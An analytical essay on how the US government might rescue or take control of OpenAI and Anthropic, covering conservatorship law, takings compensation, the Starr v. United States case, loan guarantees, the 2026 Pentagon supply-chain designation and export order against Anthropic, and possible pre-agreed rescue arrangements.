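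Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or to declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. The two threats are hard to reconcile. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned him down a day before the deadline.

This was a weaker test than a rescue would be, because Anthropic had plenty of willing investors and Hegseth was asking for a contract term, not a stake. The views of the people in charge also probably mattered more than the legal form. The court's account of the talks describes decisions by Amodei and his executives, not by the trustees, and OpenAI, which a charity controls, announced its own Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

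Unlike the bankers, the Foundation's directors could truthfully tell the Treasury that they can't sign a sale that afternoon, because they have promised California and Delaware 21 days' notice before they consent to a change of control. They would have no such excuse for non-voting preferred stock, which doesn't need the Foundation's approval.

Officials might also have influence over individual directors. Robin Vince, who joined both OpenAI boards in July, runs BNY, which was one of the nine banks in 2008 and still answers to federal regulators. Anthropic's trustees are harder to pressure because they have no money at stake in the company, but officials could instead pressure the directors the trustees elected.

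Most of these people would probably accept money that kept the laboratory running, for the same reason OpenAI's board gave way in 2023. They would find it much harder to justify giving up the mission in return.

### What Congress could write

Before July 2008 there was "no clear statutory authority" for handling the insolvency of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency*. That month Congress passed a housing law that let a federal regulator take over both companies. Outside bankruptcy, AI companies are now in much the same position as Fannie and Freddie were before that law. Its main clauses would work just as well against a charity or a trust.

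| Clause in the 2008 law | Effect if Congress copied it for AI companies |
|---|---|
| The conservator takes over the powers of every stockholder, director and officer | The Foundation, Anthropic's trust and its founders could no longer use their special shares |
| No state agency can direct the conservator | The attorneys general could not insist on 21 days' notice |
| Courts cannot restrain the conservator's use of its powers | No judge could pause a sale, as one did at Hershey |
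| Directors who consent in good faith are safe from shareholder lawsuits | OpenAI Group's and Anthropic's directors would have less reason to resist |

The regulator, the FHFA (2008), said that all these powers passed to the conservator "immediately" once the agency's director signed an order. Under a similar conservatorship at OpenAI, the Foundation would still exist and could keep making grants, but it would have no say over OpenAI Group until the conservatorship ended. Fannie Mae's has lasted more than 18 years.

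Fannie Mae's shareholders sued when the government later changed the terms of its investment to take nearly all the profits. The D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the 2008 law barred most of their claims, some because the shareholders' rights had passed to the conservator. A few contract claims survived, and in 2023 a jury awarded shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac $612 million.

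Congress created Fannie Mae, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. That difference wouldn't protect them, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. The best-known constitutional protection for a charity's charter, the Contract Clause, wouldn't help either, because it restricts only the states. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1819 to stop New Hampshire from taking over Dartmouth College, ruling that the college's charter was a contract.

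The president can't do the same alone. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The government could still use the act to make an AI company serve the Pentagon first, but not to replace the company's board.

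### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts normally award what the owner lost, which could be very little at a failing company. If OpenAI's debts exceeded its assets by $100 billion, the Foundation's ordinary shares would be close to worthless, and so would its claim for compensation.

The claim could be large at a solvent company. If OpenAI's ordinary shares were worth $80 billion and the right to appoint its board another $20 billion, the Foundation could claim up to $36.8 billion for its 21% stake and the appointment right. The money would fund a great deal of health research, but the Foundation would have no influence over which models OpenAI released.

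Anthropic's trust would do worse, because its share carries no right to money and a court might award it almost nothing. Compensation protects a charity's wealth fairly well but does very little to protect a mission.

Courts have rejected similar claims by the owners of seized banks, partly because anyone who buys into a bank knows that regulators can take it over. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic didn't buy under a law that allowed such a takeover, so they would have a better argument. But a strong claim for compensation rarely stops a seizure, so owners generally have to sue for the money after they have lost the company.

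### Starr v. United States

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, spent years seeking compensation for the 79.9% stake the government took in the company in 2008. The firm, run by AIG's former chief executive Hank Greenberg, sought more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders, according to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. US* (2017). Paulson and Ben Bernanke, who is now an Anthropic trustee, testified at the trial.

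In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled in *Starr International Co. v. United States* that the government had broken the law by taking equity in AIG. The Federal Reserve Act let the New York Fed lend to AIG but not take its equity, as a Harvard Law Review comment on the case explains. The court called the stake an illegal exaction, meaning that the government had taken property without legal authority. But it awarded the shareholders nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and they had therefore lost nothing they would otherwise have kept.

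In 2017 Starr lost even the finding that the stake was illegal. The Federal Circuit ordered the claims over the stake dismissed because any right to sue belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. AIG's board had decided in 2013 not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, nearly ten years after the rescue, so the courts never settled whether the government could take the stock.

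The government may owe nothing for imposing illegal rescue terms if the company would otherwise have failed. A later law or a stricter judge could change that, but officials arranging a rescue over a weekend would not worry much about a lawsuit that would take many years to resolve.

### Who could sue for a charity?

The Foundation would be better placed to sue than Starr was. If the government took shares in OpenAI Group for too little money, the claim would belong to OpenAI Group, but the Foundation appoints that company's directors and could replace them if they refused to sue. If the government took away the Foundation's right to appoint directors, the Foundation could probably sue in its own name, because no other shareholder has the right to appoint them.

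The attorneys general would have more trouble suing, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that a state can't sue the federal government to protect its citizens from a federal law. California could argue that it was defending its own power to supervise charities, but it would have an easier case against the Foundation's directors for signing. Members of the public almost certainly couldn't sue.

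At Anthropic, the trustees could sue over the loss of their share, but they would struggle to put a price on it. The company and its long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement against the trustees, but not against the government.

Like Starr in 2015, all of these plaintiffs would win little or nothing in damages if the company had been about to fail. An injunction before the deal closed would help them much more, but a statute like the one for Fannie Mae would rule it out.

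### Help that needs no control

Officials might not need to fight over control to rescue an AI company. In 1971 Congress guaranteed up to $250 million of loans to Lockheed, a defence contractor that was running out of cash. The plan passed the Senate by one vote. The government took no shares, and Lockheed repaid the banks and paid the government fees for the guarantee.

The same approach would get past most of the consents at OpenAI and Anthropic:

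| Form of help | Consent at OpenAI | Consent at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Loan without security | OpenAI Group's board | The board |
| Loan secured on the models | The board; possibly the Foundation if the lender seizes them | The board; possibly notice to the trust if the lender seizes them |
| Guarantee of a data-centre owner's debt | Usually none | Usually none |
| Advance purchase of AI services | Management or the board, though the Safety and Security Committee can still hold back a new model | Management or the board |
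| Computing power on federal machines | Management, perhaps with conditions from the committee | Management, perhaps with notice to the trust if a model moves |
| Any of these with warrants | The board; the Foundation too if the shares vote on directors | The board; the founders too if the charter doesn't authorise enough shares |

This table is an inference from the published rules, and private contracts could add other vetoes.

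A federal guarantee can cost taxpayers a lot, even though the government pays nothing at first. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes for Anthropic's chips carry 9% interest. If a guarantee cut that to 5%, it would save about $1.7 billion a year in interest. If there were a 10% chance of default and half the money could be recovered, the guarantee would cost taxpayers $2.1 billion on average, and $21 billion if the default happened.

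Advance purchases would have to be enormous to make a difference. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. To fill a $35 billion gap in one year, the government would need to buy about 350 times that annual amount. It would also be paying for services the company might never deliver if it went bankrupt.

Free computing power would help more directly, since these companies spend most of their money on computing. The government could let a laboratory use federal supercomputers, or take over some of its data-centre leases if the landlords agreed. But the federal machines already have other users, and their capacity is small compared with computing commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

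A more basic weakness of loans is that they add as much debt as cash. Suppose a company owes $300 billion and its business is worth $200 billion. If the government lends it $50 billion, it has $250 billion of assets and $350 billion of debts, so it is still $100 billion short. If the government buys $50 billion of shares instead, the gap halves to $50 billion. Loans and guarantees therefore suit a company that is short of cash but solvent, while an insolvent one needs new capital or creditors who will accept less than they are owed.

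A loan can also give the lender control. Lenders often limit what a borrower may spend and reserve the right to demand repayment if the chief executive leaves. A government with $50 billion at risk would want more than that, perhaps a veto over the budget. If the terms went far enough, California's attorney general could reasonably call the arrangement a change of control.

### What federal pressure achieved in 2026

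The federal government used two of its powers against Anthropic in 2026 without owning any of the company. Both times it was trying to restrict Anthropic, not rescue it, but these cases are the best evidence of what officials can do when an AI company's leaders refuse to cooperate.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said it would have to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

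Anthropic complied the same day, although it said the order didn't specify the national-security concerns. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). An unnamed senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" over the model's vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June after a review.

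No vote by Anthropic's founders or trustees could have kept the models on sale. An order like this could be fatal for a company short of cash. If it had halved Anthropic's sales for 18 days, the company would have lost about $1.6 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. But the order didn't change who elected the board or give the government any shares, and a government that used such an order to try to save a company would destroy the revenue it hoped to protect.

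The Pentagon's designation came earlier and lasted longer. On 27 February, just over an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, so a ban that broad could have cut Anthropic off from much of its computing power. The Pentagon gave formal notice on 4 March that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

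Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on risks from an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld by two votes to one |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
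| Position in early December | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, also ruled against Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She pointed out that a Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling still lets the government lawfully end its own contracts with Anthropic.

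The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) read the 2018 law much more broadly. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the judges treated that as a risk even if the company's intentions were good. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's statement that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

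On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No later decision is known.

The designation didn't make Anthropic drop its two restrictions, nor did it deter investors, who valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but the court suspended most of them within a month. Officials also found it hard to isolate the company while other agencies, including the National Security Agency, were reportedly starting to use its Mythos model.

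A company in need of rescue would be in a much weaker position because it couldn't wait a month for a court order, and customers might leave as soon as they heard about the threat. Henderson's warning would then apply to a board that rejected the terms of a rescue. Lin's ruling might give the board some protection if officials punished it for speaking out, but the D.C. Circuit's would give it little, because it treats refusing a contract term as a business decision, not protected speech.

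### What could the parties agree in advance?

The Foundation, Anthropic's trust and the government could settle some of these questions before a crisis. The ideas below are inferences from existing law and banking, not published proposals for AI companies. Each would speed up a rescue by giving up some of the time or discretion that protects the mission.

The two attorneys general could agree a standing procedure with OpenAI. They would name the officials who would handle an emergency, choose an independent financial adviser now and promise to review a rescue within five days if it met certain conditions. For a company losing $1 billion a week, saving 16 days would avoid about $2.3 billion in losses. The charity would have less time to find a better buyer, but this is a modest drawback because both states would keep their right to go to court.

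The Foundation could also approve some rescues conditionally. For example, it could consent now to a government purchase of voting shares that takes effect only if OpenAI has less than 60 days of cash, and only if the Safety and Security Committee keeps its powers. It probably couldn't do this for a sale of the whole company, because a notice to California that didn't name the buyer would omit a material fact. But directors would be consenting without knowing what the company's models could do by the time the rescue took effect, and managers could trigger the cash condition by overspending.

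Shares that gain votes in an emergency would weaken the mission the most. The bank shares that the Treasury bought in 2008, for example, let it elect two directors after six missed dividends. An AI company could issue similar shares with a limit on board seats and an end date. But a government that held them might be able to create the emergency itself. An order like the one in June could reduce the company's sales until it missed a payment, which would give the government the votes.

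Debt that turns into non-voting shares would avoid that danger. Economists proposed such debt for banks in the early 2000s, and European banks have since issued a lot of it. If a bank's capital falls too low, the debt automatically becomes shares or loses its value, so nobody has to consent during the crisis. An AI company could use a minimum cash balance as the trigger. The Foundation's ordinary stake would shrink, but the Foundation would still appoint the board. Investors would want a high interest rate, and an automatic trigger doesn't prevent lawsuits. Bondholders went to court after Swiss regulators wiped out about $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds in 2023.

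The easiest step would be a plan like the "living wills" that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large American banks to write, setting out how they could fail without a bailout. OpenAI's plan would list every consent a rescuer needs and attach the contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's powers. Anthropic's would attach the full trust agreement. The mission would lose very little, although the plan would also help a hostile rescuer look for ways round the required consents.
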